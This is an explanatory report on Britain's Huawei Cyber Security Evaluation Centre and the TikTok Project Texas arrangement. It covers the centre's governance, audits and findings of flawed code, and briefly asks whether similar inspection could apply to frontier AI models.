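# Government evaluation centres for proprietary code: Huawei in Britain, TikTok in the United States, and what carries over to frontier AI models

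## What is a government evaluation centre for company code, and why have one?

At a government evaluation centre for company code, security specialists working to a government's instructions examine one company's secret software and equipment. Their reports help the government decide how far the country can rely on that company's products. Britain has had such a centre for Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, since November 2010. It is called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), or the Huawei centre for short. The United States spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating over a comparable arrangement for the video app TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China.

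Both arrangements address the same problem. A country depends on a product because its phone networks run on it or half the population uses it. The government does not fully trust the maker, usually because a foreign state has power over the company. The product's workings are a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can check them.

### Ban, accept, or inspect

A government in this position can ban the product, accept the risk, or keep the product in use while inspecting it and limiting the harm it could do.

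A ban removes the supplier, but it takes years and costs money. In 2020 the UK government announced that phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after December of that year and had until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that this would cause a cumulative delay to 5G of two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, according to Civil Service World's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*. Fortune (2020) gave the sum as $2.5 billion. These were forecasts made on the day of the announcement, and the actual cost may differ.

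The American figures come from more detailed records, because the United States repays smaller phone companies for removing equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese firm. The *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) lists $4.98 billion in cost estimates approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms. Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion, and the FCC borrowed the remaining $3.08 billion in March 2025. By June 2026, some six years after the programme's founding law, companies had certified full removal for 53 of the 126 applications from carriers with two million customers or fewer. The distrusted equipment keeps carrying calls until a company finishes removing it, so choosing a ban that takes seven years to carry out also means accepting the equipment's use in the meantime.

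Bans can weaken security too. In 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, counted the major suppliers of access equipment, which connects customers to a network and includes phone masts. There were three for mobile networks (Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei) and two for fixed-line networks (Nokia and Huawei). Without Huawei, the fixed-line networks would have had one major supplier, Nokia, and a single serious fault in its products could have affected all of them. The NCSC also warned that rushing to replace Huawei's equipment would leave operators almost no capacity to improve their defences against other attackers.

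When a government bans an app, most of the burden falls on its users. TikTok had more than 170 million users in the United States, who uploaded over 5.5 billion videos in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that an effective ban on such a platform "certainly burdens those users' expressive activity". A government can soften a ban by letting the product stay if the distrusted owner sells it. The burden then depends on whether a sale is feasible in the time allowed.

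Accepting the risk costs nothing at first, and there is a case for it. TikTok argued in court that China was unlikely to demand its user data because China had more effective ways of getting the same information. Telecoms networks also face attacks whoever supplies them, and the NCSC is certain that some will succeed. The case for accepting the risk depends on how much danger a particular supplier adds. In advice to telecoms operators, the NCSC (2020) listed factors that can make a supplier a "high-risk vendor", including its home state's influence over it, that state's ability to mount cyber attacks, home laws that could force the company to break British law, and the quality of its engineering. The NCSC advised that using such a supplier without restrictions would create a risk that nobody could effectively mitigate.

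Mitigation means measures that reduce the risk from a supplier while its product stays in use. Inspection is usually one of several such measures. In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators to keep high-risk vendors out of the core of the network, the part that checks who subscribers are and directs their traffic. In 5G and full-fibre networks, operators were to limit each high-risk vendor to 35% of the remaining equipment of each type. The cap balanced the risk from the vendor against the risk of having too few suppliers. Operators were also told not to use two high-risk vendors in the same network, or to put such vendors' access equipment near certain sites important to national security. They were to use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed a mitigation strategy for it. Huawei was the only company with such a strategy, which included the work of the Huawei centre.

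American practice relies more on contracts. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign investments for national security risk, can sign a mitigation agreement with a company and then monitor whether the company complies. CFIUS was monitoring dozens of these agreements in early 2023, according to *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023).

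Inspecting and managing is expensive. TikTok estimated that Project Texas, its plan to satisfy the US government, would cost $1.5 billion to set up and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run. Most of that would have paid for a separate American subsidiary, and code review was only one part of the work. The figures need some caution because TikTok gave them at a private briefing for academics and think-tank scholars, when it had every reason to look committed. Perault also discloses that the university centre he directs has taken money from the company. The government has to commit scarce specialists and accept a risk that never quite goes away, but it can keep using the product. The company keeps its market and can show its code to a few approved people without publishing it.

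### Source code, binaries and hidden flaws

Why should inspectors need to see the code at all, when they could simply test the product? A small example helps. Suppose a phone company fits its equipment cabinets with an electronic lock that opens when someone types the right five-digit code. The engineer who programs the lock might write:

`if (typed_code == stored_code) unlock();`

This is source code, the human-readable text of a program. The chip inside the lock cannot run it. Software tools first have to translate it into a binary, the machine-readable program that runs on the device, and the process of translation is a build. (Engineers also use "a build" for one result of the process.) On a common type of processor, the heart of that line could come out as:

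`39 D8 75 05 E8 ...`

The first two bytes compare the two numbers. The next two make the chip skip the following five bytes if the numbers differ. Those five bytes, starting with E8, are the instruction that opens the lock. The binary doesn't include the helpful names or any comments the engineer left. A specialist can work out what a binary does, but this takes a very long time for a large program, so inspectors ask for the source code.

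An inspector who reads the source code learns about the lock only if the binary that the lock runs was built from that code. Evidence that the two match is called binary equivalence. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Britain's NCSC expects to be able to link the source code Huawei supplies to the products in British networks easily, and expects any differences to be easy to explain.

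Now suppose the engineer forgot to limit the number of wrong guesses. An attacker with a gadget that types ten codes a second could try all 100,000 combinations in under three hours. The missing limit is a vulnerability: a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Compare it with this version of the program, in which the two upright strokes mean "or":

`if (typed_code == stored_code || typed_code == 40417) unlock();`

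Here the code 40417 opens every lock the company has ever sold. This is a backdoor, a hidden way in (or a hidden behaviour) that somebody put there on purpose. A customer testing the lock from outside would find it only by happening to type 40417. If the secret were a password of twenty random characters, they would be unlikely to find it however long they tested. Someone reading the source code of a program this short would notice it in seconds. But real telecoms software is vastly longer, and a competent saboteur would not leave the secret number in plain view.

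The saboteur might not need a secret number. An engineer could leave out the guess limit deliberately, and the inspector would see the same code as if the engineer had forgotten it. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, treat this as a question of deniability. They point out that writers had used "backdoor" without a rigorous definition, and that analysts still find the vast majority of real backdoors by laborious manual work. The danger to the cabinet's owner is much the same either way, but intent matters more to a government deciding whether it can keep dealing with the supplier.

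### Assurance

The minister who decides whether a supplier may stay relies on assurance, meaning justified confidence that someone is managing the risk, and does not read the code. In the British system, the Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC, judges whether the Huawei centre is competent and independent, and advises the National Security Adviser. The adviser then gives assurance to ministers, Parliament and ultimately the public. At every step people rely on the judgement of others closer to the evidence, so their confidence depends on the inspectors as well as on the product.

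The assurance an inspection gives depends on the evidence behind it. An inspector who has read only the lock's unlocking routine has grounds for confidence in little beyond that routine. Reading the whole program justifies more confidence, and matching it to the binary in the lock justifies more still, though the inspector may still have overlooked something. Auditors use the term "reasonable assurance" for a level that is high but short of certainty. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that audits the Huawei centre's independence, reports on whether the centre's controls provide it.

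What the NCSC calls "sufficient assurance" depends on how the equipment is used, so evidence that is good enough for a base station may be too weak for the core of the network. Under the NCSC's 2020 advice, a high-risk vendor's equipment could serve up to 35% of the base stations in a 5G network but could have no place in the core, where the NCSC judged the risk impossible to manage. A flaw at one base station affects the customers nearby, while control of the core could expose or disable the whole network.

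### The two companies

Britain has kept Huawei under some form of special management since the company began supplying the country's networks. Huawei had a large share of the British market, and the NCSC was concerned that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could oblige it to act in ways harmful to Britain. The NCSC also assessed that the Chinese state and associated groups had carried out cyber attacks on Britain and would continue to do so. An attacker could use telecoms equipment to spy on the traffic passing through it or to disrupt a service that everyone depends on. Staff at a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, which Huawei owned and the NCSC directed, inspected the company's code.

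With TikTok, American officials distrusted ByteDance, which owned the app's recommendation algorithm and developed and maintained it in China. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist the state's intelligence work. The US government worried that China might use TikTok's user data to track the locations of federal employees, assemble material for blackmail and spy on companies. It also worried that China could covertly change which videos Americans saw. Such manipulation is harder for an inspector to look for, since TikTok, like other platforms, already promotes and demotes videos for business reasons. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked in the same case that "covert content manipulation" to one person is "editorial discretion" to another. Officials were also concerned about weak security in the software, whether accidental or deliberate. Under Project Texas, the American company Oracle would have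 examined the code, alongside a separate inspector whom CFIUS had to approve.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineers write source code to train and run it, but its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, a huge collection of numbers set during training. Governments and businesses increasingly depend on frontier models from a handful of companies. Many of these companies keep their weights secret, and outsiders have limited means of checking such a model for hidden flaws or tampering. Britain faced a similar mix of dependence and secrecy with Huawei, so people now ask whether a permanent inspection centre could work for AI developers too.

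## Who controlled Britain's Huawei centre, and how independent was it?

The Huawei centre grew out of a contract that BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, awarded to Huawei in December 2005. BT had told government officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in working on its planned £10 billion upgrade. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), the officials considered blocking Huawei under a 1984 telecoms law. They held back because the government might have owed BT hundreds of millions of pounds in compensation, and a block could have caused diplomatic and trade problems. They did not tell ministers about the security concerns until January 2006, when they needed the Home Secretary's agreement to help BT monitor Huawei's work. The committee, a group of MPs and peers who examine the work of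 the intelligence agencies, was "shocked" by this.

For the first few years BT managed the risk itself, with technical help from GCHQ. Then Huawei won contracts with other phone companies, and the government wanted similar protection for them. In February 2010 the government raised its concerns with Huawei's British subsidiary and proposed an evaluation centre. The centre opened that November at Huawei's expense. Its main job was to check software updates, because GCHQ's specialists thought an attacker would most likely hide malicious code in them.

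The centre started slowly. Huawei's headquarters worried about letting all of its code leave China, and the inspectors could not download the first "platform" code, which they needed for a full assessment, until March 2012. Phone companies could also choose whether to use the centre, and by early 2013 three of the five that bought Huawei equipment were using it.

### The criticism of 2013 and the review that followed

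The committee reported on 6 June 2013. Its members had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it, but they learned that the director and staff all worked for Huawei. The committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" that was highly unlikely to provide the necessary assurance, or to look as if it did. It recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead.

GCHQ had already defended the arrangement to the committee. It argued that Huawei's engineers were more likely to listen to colleagues than to outside contractors, and that employees could use the company's database of known flaws, which Huawei almost never opened to outsiders. GCHQ also trusted the director, who had spent 40 years at the agency and had sole control of the centre's budget and hiring.

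The Intelligence and Security Committee found these arguments unconvincing. Better engineering would reduce accidental flaws but would not protect Britain from one that someone at Huawei had created deliberately. GCHQ had also made its case easier by comparing Huawei's employees with outside contractors, when the committee was proposing GCHQ's own staff, with whom Huawei would have less commercial reason to be secretive. If the government still refused to move the staff to GCHQ, the committee wanted it at least to help select them and have GCHQ formally audit their work.

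The Prime Minister, David Cameron, announced the government's reply on 18 July in a written statement, *Foreign Involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). In the reply, *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013), the government conceded that officials should have told ministers about the BT contract. It left the question of who should employ the centre's staff to a review by Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser.

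The UK government published a summary of that review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, on 17 December 2013. In it, Darroch accepted that having Huawei employ the centre's staff appeared to create conflicts of interest, but concluded that this was the best way to keep full access to the company's products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. Darroch also saw a risk that taxpayers would become liable for losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers.

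The committee's main proposal on staff was therefore rejected, but most of its fallback proposal was accepted. Until then GCHQ could only veto appointments, by refusing security clearance, and Darroch recommended that the agency lead the selection of senior staff. The review also proposed an Oversight Board, a yearly audit of the centre's independence, and formal rules on how quickly Huawei had to supply code and equipment. The government set up the Board in early 2014.

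### Who held which power

The Board's terms of reference and annual reports describe the resulting division of powers. GCHQ acted for the government at first, and the NCSC later took over most of GCHQ's role.

| Power | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Ownership and funding | Huawei |
| Annual budget | Huawei and the centre agreed it, and the managing director controlled the spending |
| Senior appointments | GCHQ led the process, but GCHQ and Huawei had to agree on the candidate |
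| Terms of employment | Huawei's British subsidiary |
| Security clearance | The government |
| Choice of products to examine | The NCSC, after discussion with the phone companies and the centre |
| Supply of code and equipment | Huawei's headquarters |
| Disagreements on the Oversight Board | GCHQ, as chair, had the final say |
| Changes to the Board's terms of reference | Every member had to confirm them in writing |
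| Yearly audit | The government paid, and the Board's chair and deputy chair agreed on the auditor |

GCHQ led on appointments, but the choice of a new managing director showed the limits of its power. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* describes the process. Huawei drafted the job description, GCHQ approved it, and together they chose three candidates to interview. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security and the Board's chair, led the interview panel. The other members were GCHQ's technical director and John Suffolk, Huawei's global cyber security officer and a former senior British civil servant. The choice had to be unanimous, so neither the government nor Huawei could impose its own candidate. The panel chose David Pollington of Microsoft, who travelled to Shenzhen in January 2015 so that Huawei could ratify the appointment. The government thought the process too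 slow and complicated.

An executive from Huawei's headquarters served as deputy chair of the Oversight Board. Government officials held six of the eleven seats in the Board's first year and five by 2021, when three members came from Huawei and two from BT and Vodafone. The centre's managing director held the remaining seat. The Board worked by consensus and GCHQ could settle any dispute, so the government's loss of its majority mattered less. However, by 2021 any change to the Board's own rules required written confirmation from every member, so on paper Huawei could block one.

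The NCSC's most useful power was probably its say over which products the centre evaluated. The phone companies, the centre and the NCSC set priorities together each year, and one of the NCSC's technical directors signed off the programme. They ranked types of equipment by how widely the phone companies used them, how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could reach them. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* notes that the Board did not normally see the full programme. BT and Vodafone had seats on the Board, and the list of products would have shown them what their competitors planned to launch. The auditors saw a risk that the Board would not notice if Huawei pressed the centre to change the programme. GCHQ did see the programme, so the safeguard depended on GCHQ noticing any such change.

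### Staff, vetting and budget

Everyone at the centre needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. It allows frequent, uncontrolled access to classified information. Clearance typically took six months. Until they were cleared, new recruits worked under escort and on probation, and in the early years they did not contribute directly to evaluation reports. In 2018 one recruit failed the vetting and had to leave.

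These rules kept the centre small. It had 22 employees in January 2013 and 25 at the end of 2014. By the end of 2018 there were 38, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. Six people resigned during 2019 and the number fell as low as 34, but it recovered to 39 by December and was the same at the end of 2020. Huawei itself had 170,000 employees in 2015.

Phone companies told the auditors in 2014 that the centre needed people with rare technical skills who could pass the vetting and were willing to work in Banbury. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications. It interviewed 115 people by phone and 29 in person, and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one of them then withdrew. Recruitment agencies put forward 67 people who did not meet the basic conditions for clearance. Some earlier recruits had resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire.

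Money seems to have been less of an obstacle. Huawei's budget for 2019 and 2020 allowed for 40 employees, plus two for flexibility, which was slightly more than the centre managed to hire. The budget rose by 60% from 2017 to 2018, though part of the increase paid for a move to a larger building. Still, Huawei had to agree to each budget, and a company in that position could have tried to weaken inspection by paying for fewer inspectors.

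Huawei could also have tried to occupy the inspectors with work unrelated to Britain. The centre did a small amount of work on equipment for customers in other countries. GCHQ knew about this, and the HCSEC Oversight Board found no harm to the British programme. But the auditors pointed out that Huawei's letter setting out the director's powers gave no explicit right to refuse such work or to put British work first. The Board still listed this as unresolved in 2016.

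### What happened when the centre found a flaw

Suppose an analyst in Banbury discovered that an attacker could crash a Huawei base station by sending it a malformed message. The centre would first assess how serious the flaw was for Britain. It would then report the result to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, as it had done since 2012. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the NCSC was supposed to judge the risk to the country, the phone companies to decide how to protect their networks, and Huawei's headquarters to work on a repair.

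Simultaneous reporting prevented Huawei from reviewing findings before the government saw them. For about four and a half months in 2015, however, the centre could not send its encrypted reports to GCHQ electronically because GCHQ had let its encryption key expire. The phone companies still received their reports, and the centre raised the most significant problems with GCHQ directly.

Huawei needs the details of a flaw to fix it, but the NCSC feared that the Chinese state could compel Huawei's help. The state might then learn about a flaw before British networks were safe. The procedure therefore made an exception for flaws of national significance. Huawei might have to wait for the full details of these while the NCSC and the phone companies reduced the danger. Such cases were rare, but in one in 2019, people on Huawei's payroll knew more for a time about a flaw in a Huawei product than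 its headquarters did.

### The Ernst & Young audits

Each year the Board commissioned Ernst & Young to examine whether the centre could work without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. The auditors themselves held Developed Vetting clearance. They looked at the centre's budget, personnel, purchasing, planning and reporting, and at Huawei's cooperation with it. In the first year they ran a test audit before the real one, partly to give the centre a chance to deal with any problems.

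The Board also agreed that the auditors would not judge the quality of the technical work or the ability of individual staff. The NCSC reviewed technical competence separately and rated it highly, but it also directed the centre's work. The auditors did not examine who could enter the building or get into its computers, or whether the overall governance model was sensible. This last exclusion matters most here, because it meant the audits tested only whether the agreed safeguards worked. They could not settle the committee's 2013 question of whether a centre belonging to Huawei could ever provide proper assurance.

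Within those limits, the results were good. The auditors had no major concerns in the early years and rated every weakness they found then as low risk. Several of those weaknesses still matter, because they concern ways Huawei could have put pressure on the centre.

Pay was one way Huawei could influence the centre. In the first audit, which the Board received in January 2015, Ernst & Young found that Huawei's British managers calculated the staff's bonuses and that the centre's own managers heard about them only afterwards. By the following year, the centre's managers awarded the bonuses and Huawei confirmed them without changes. But the chief executive of Huawei UK still decided the managing director's bonus, which was a significant part of the director's pay. The auditors warned that Huawei could use it to reward or discourage particular behaviour. The Board accepted the risk as reasonable.

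Late deliveries were a more persistent problem. Under the rules described in 2016, Huawei had 15 working days to supply software and 21 weeks to supply hardware. In that year's audit sample, it was late in meeting one of four software requests and one of 21 hardware requests, and the HCSEC Oversight Board accepted that neither delay was Huawei's fault. In 2020, Huawei was late in meeting six of the nine hardware requests. The auditors had reported similar delays in previous years, and the Board listed the issue as unresolved in its 2021 report. The Board was satisfied that the delays had not affected the centre's work and said that it could accept "small deviations". Two-thirds of requests is a large share to describe that way, but the auditors' discussions with staff revealed no delay that the centre had needed to escalate.

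The 2020 audit also found a gap in the managing director's authority. The director's control over money, hiring and purchasing, and therefore the director's independence, depended on a letter that Huawei had to sign and keep renewing. The existing letter ran until 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in issuing the next one. It later did so, and the Board found no harm to the centre's independence.

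### Did Huawei's ownership matter?

The strongest evidence for the centre's independence is the criticism of Huawei that the HCSEC Oversight Board published. In 2017 the Board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". By 2019 it offered only "limited assurance", because the centre's inspectors had found serious defects in Huawei's engineering, and it repeated this judgement in 2020. Huawei executives sat on the Board, and its members agreed both reports unanimously. Huawei would probably not have allowed such damaging conclusions if it could control what its employees in Banbury reported.

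GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that it did its own technical work to check and build on the centre's findings, so an inspector who hid a serious flaw would have risked being caught.

This is good evidence that the inspectors could report poor engineering, but weaker evidence that they could have reported deliberate sabotage. Huawei could admit to careless programming and promise to improve. It also had a commercial reason to tolerate criticism, since the committee thought that cooperating in Britain would help the company prove its trustworthiness to other governments. Proof of a backdoor would have destroyed that benefit. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it saw, so the arrangement was never publicly tested on sabotage. The committee's complaint that Huawei's employees were checking Huawei for deliberate wrongdoing is therefore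 still partly valid, although vetting and GCHQ's own checks reduced the danger.

Huawei influenced what the inspectors had to work with more than what they wrote. It supplied the money, the code and the equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2021 that "a contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom in 2020 to decide which products the centre examined. The Board linked the problem to uncertainty over a telecoms security bill then before Parliament, but did not describe the contract or say who was responsible. It wrote that nothing should constrain the NCSC's discretion "legally or practically", a point it made four times in the report, and added that Huawei understood its position.

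GCHQ had worried about contracts for years, and had told the committee that contractual requirements were "the most fragile part" of the strategy for managing Huawei. The Board had little direct control over them because its terms of reference excluded the commercial relationship between Huawei and the phone companies. The centre moved to a separate Huawei subsidiary in November 2020. None of Ernst & Young's four audit findings for that year concerned the contractual matter, and the Board concluded from the audit that the centre's independence had operated "robustly and effectively". The centre therefore passed its independence audit in a year when the NCSC was not fully free to choose what the centre inspected.

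## What did the Huawei centre find, and did Huawei fix it?

The inspectors in Banbury kept finding serious flaws in Huawei's software. Huawei repaired most of the flaws they reported, though some repairs were slow and one introduced a new flaw. The Oversight Board also wanted Huawei to stop producing so many flaws, but in seven annual reports it never concluded that the company had learned to do so.

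### Testing one product or a whole network

From 2015 the centre ran two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, inspectors tested one Huawei product by itself, generally without knowing how a phone company planned to use it. The HCSEC Oversight Board described this work in 2016 as relatively mechanistic. Automated tools checked how the product handled unexpected messages, whether it met the security standard Huawei had declared for it, and whether its code contained common mistakes. The centre's staff wrote some of these tools specifically for Huawei's technology. Product evaluations mostly covered minor updates to familiar equipment and products that an attacker could not easily reach. The early ones still found many flaws, including some that Huawei could have found itself, before shipping the product, by using widely available scanning software.

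A solution evaluation covered a phone company's whole deployment, which might combine many Huawei products. The inspectors imitated the company's network as closely as they could, using its real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. For example, a base station might obey maintenance commands from any computer on the phone company's internal network. That may be harmless if the company has sealed the network off, but dangerous if a customer's phone can reach it. A product evaluation could reveal that the base station accepts such commands, while a solution evaluation could also reveal who can send them. Solution evaluations took much more work than product evaluations, and from 2012 the centre aimed to do only four a year.

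The centre's product evaluations rose from ten in 2015 to 27 in 2017, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. It completed 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019, but 24 in 2020, because staff could do their core work only inside the secure building and Covid restrictions limited how many could be there. The centre also finished three solution evaluations in both 2017 and 2018, four in 2019 and five in 2020.

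The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average it did. But Huawei often supplied different versions of the same product to different phone companies. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that in 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four companies. Huawei said all five belonged to one worldwide product line. The NCSC saw no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections in other countries to reduce the centre's work.

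The centre also had no power to stop a phone company from using a product. In one case, its evaluation of a system for handling text messages ran into problems, but the phone company installed the system anyway. The company was expected to move to a later version that the centre could evaluate, but it had not done so by the time of the 2018 report.

The centre told phone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and about significantly more in 2019. These totals are a poor guide to whether Huawei was getting better or worse, because inspectors who do more evaluations with better tools will find more flaws. The NCSC attributed the rise in 2019 to the centre's growing effectiveness and to a few badly written components. It did not think Huawei's software had deteriorated further, but it saw no marked improvement.

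Many of the flaws the centre found were basic mistakes, such as factory-set passwords, weak encryption and software that crashed when it received an unexpected message. An attacker who knew about these flaws and could reach the equipment might have been able to read customers' traffic or, in some cases, shut a network down. Most British phone companies had designed their networks to make the equipment hard to reach. The NCSC knew of no case in Britain where anyone had exploited the flaws reported for 2019.

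### The 4G base station

The clearest test of whether Huawei was improving came in 2018. That June, the Oversight Board met at Huawei's site in Shanghai and asked the centre to compare two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the LTE eNodeB, which connects customers' phones to the network. Huawei had been introducing better engineering methods and expected them to be in general use by about the time it finished writing the later version. The NCSC did not expect that version to be flawless but hoped for broad and consistent improvement.

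The inspectors looked at how Huawei used OpenSSL, a free package of code that many programs use to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL often handles data from strangers, so a flaw in it can give an attacker a way in. Its maintainers publish repairs, which also reveal the flaws to attackers, so a company that uses OpenSSL needs to install the repairs quickly.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the earlier version of the base station's software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL from four releases. It also contained 304 partial copies from 14 releases, along with smaller fragments and files that Huawei's engineers had modified. Whenever OpenSSL's maintainers announced a flaw, Huawei would have had to work out which copies contained it and fix each one. If the engineers missed one, the base station could remain vulnerable.

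The later version had six full copies from two releases and 17 partial copies from three. This was an improvement, because Huawei had far fewer copies to keep track of, but the fragments and modified files remained. The later version also appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. An attacker could have looked these up instead of having to find new ones.

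The problem extended beyond the base station. During the Shanghai visit, NCSC staff had Huawei's engineers search the company's live development database for OpenSSL. The staff found that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL releases, including some with known vulnerabilities or no longer supported.

The centre also counted how often the base station's software used unsafe functions for handling memory. A function is a piece of code that performs one task. Suppose an engineer reserves 64 bytes of memory for a name, and somebody sends a 100-byte name. An unsafe copying function will copy all 100 bytes, and the last 36 will overwrite whatever the program has stored next to the name. The base station may then crash or, if an attacker chose those 36 bytes carefully, start to follow the attacker's instructions. A safe function also takes the size of the reserved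 space as an input, and copies no more than will fit.

The inspectors examined the binary on a circuit board that handled messages from outside the network. They looked at three families of functions, each named after a standard function in the C programming language.

| Family | What the functions do | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memcpy | Copy a set number of bytes | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
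| strcpy | Copy a piece of text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| sprintf | Assemble text from several parts | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

The 11% and 22% figures count unsafe calls, which are not necessarily vulnerabilities, because an engineer may have checked the length of the data on an earlier line. But in roughly 1,200 places the function itself offered no protection, and a single missing check at any of them could let an attacker in. The 22% figure for copying text is especially worrying, because strcpy keeps copying until it reaches a marker in the text, and an attacker may be able to decide where that marker goes. Huawei's own rules had prohibited such functions. The true totals may be higher, since the inspectors did not count indirect calls.

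Some of Huawei's source code made the problem harder to see. It contained lines like this one:

`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

This line makes the build tools replace every use of the first function with the second before they produce the binary. The first function has "safe" in its name and takes a value called `destMax`, the size of the reserved space. The second is the ordinary unsafe function, which doesn't take `destMax`. An engineer who reads the rest of the program will see a call to a safe function, but the base station will run an unsafe one.

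Another definition kept the safe function but gave it the wrong information:

`#define ANOTHER_MEMCPY(dest,src,size) memcpy_s((dest),(size),(src),(size))`

Here the program gives the length of the incoming data as the size of the reserved space, so the check can never fail. With the 100-byte name, the function checks whether 100 bytes will fit into 100 bytes, then copies them into a space that holds only 64.

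These definitions could easily have misled someone who searched the source code for forbidden functions. The inspectors avoided this problem in their count by examining the binary. They also found that engineers had inappropriately switched off warnings from code-checking tools. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". It did not accuse them of sabotage. An engineer under pressure to follow a new coding rule could write such a line just to make old code appear compliant.

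In September 2018 the Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair this one product. Huawei sent a document in October, after a one-week extension. In it, Huawei acknowledged the problems but mostly described how its processes were supposed to work, without addressing why they had failed. The Board gave the company another four weeks, but at the next meeting the NCSC found no substantive progress. When the centre examined the base station again in 2019, Huawei had fixed the specific problems from earlier reports and improved on some measures, but the inspectors still found poor coding and outdated components.

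### The old operating system

Many of Huawei's products in Britain depended on an old operating system made by another company, which the Oversight Board did not name. An operating system is the basic software that manages a device and runs its other programs. During a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017, the NCSC found that Huawei was not properly controlling some of the outside software in its products. Existing support for some of this software would end in 2020, although Huawei planned to keep the products in service longer.

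The operating system's age caused two problems. Without the maker's support, Huawei might not get fixes for newly discovered flaws. The operating system also let all its programs share the same memory, which was normal when it was designed. An attacker who exploited one program could therefore take over every other program on the same copy of the operating system. Huawei bought extended support from the maker, which helped with fixes but didn't change the shared memory.

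Huawei's longer-term answer was to move the equipment from the old software, which had known weaknesses, to its own Linux-based operating system, which had more modern protections. Some circuit boards did not have enough memory or processing power for the new software, so phone companies would have to replace them. In 2019 the NCSC also examined Huawei's plans for maintaining the new operating system and concluded that they were not practically sustainable.

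Work on the networks began 18 months after the NCSC's discovery. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with a further 35% in 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board, while another 23% reached the end of their supported life. The remaining 25% were still in use and needed work.

Huawei and its customers had fixed 52% of the boards. Another 23% had become too old for support, and the Board did not state how many of these had left the network, so adding the first three figures to get 75% would overstate how many had been fixed. The work was on schedule, even though much of it required engineers to travel to equipment around the country during the pandemic, and the Board called this progress "remarkable". It also warned that a national-scale risk remained, but expected the work planned for 2021 to reduce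 it to a manageable level.

### The broadband flaws of 2019

In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed access products, which connect homes and offices to a broadband network. The vulnerabilities were in the part of the software that handles messages from users. That code was particularly poor, and the old operating system made the flaws more dangerous because it lacked modern defences. British phone companies had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks.

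Huawei repaired the flaws by the agreed deadline, but the repair introduced another major problem. It added a command that could switch off some of the product's additional security checks. These checks are meant to limit the damage if an attacker gets past the main defences, but an attacker able to use the command could switch them off. The Board wrote that adding the command showed "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC blamed Huawei's poor repair process.

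The NCSC told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely and redesign the product's security. Huawei updated a large amount of the code but did not complete the rewrite in 2019, and at the time of the 2020 report there was no agreed date for finishing it. Huawei promised to redesign the product by June 2020. A year later the Board reported that Huawei had fixed all of these vulnerabilities and rewritten some of the code, and that the centre had examined the new version. The Board did not mention the redesign or confirm that Huawei had completed the full rewrite.

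If the centre had accepted Huawei's first repair without checking it, phone companies would have had equipment without the original flaws but with a new way to disable its defences. But checking repairs took time away from other products. In 2019 the centre spent significant effort on it, and the NCSC described the work as slow and difficult.

### The $2 billion promise

After the failed meeting about the 4G base station in late 2018, the NCSC wrote to Huawei on the Board's behalf, asking for a credible plan to repair the equipment already in Britain and prevent the same problems from recurring. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how the whole company developed software.

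The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed the money but was unconvinced. In 2019 it described the promise as "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". Huawei had been making strong security commitments since a policy paper in 2012, and the Board had seen no improvement as a result. It wanted evidence from several versions of several products, because Huawei could give special attention to a product that it knew the inspectors would examine.

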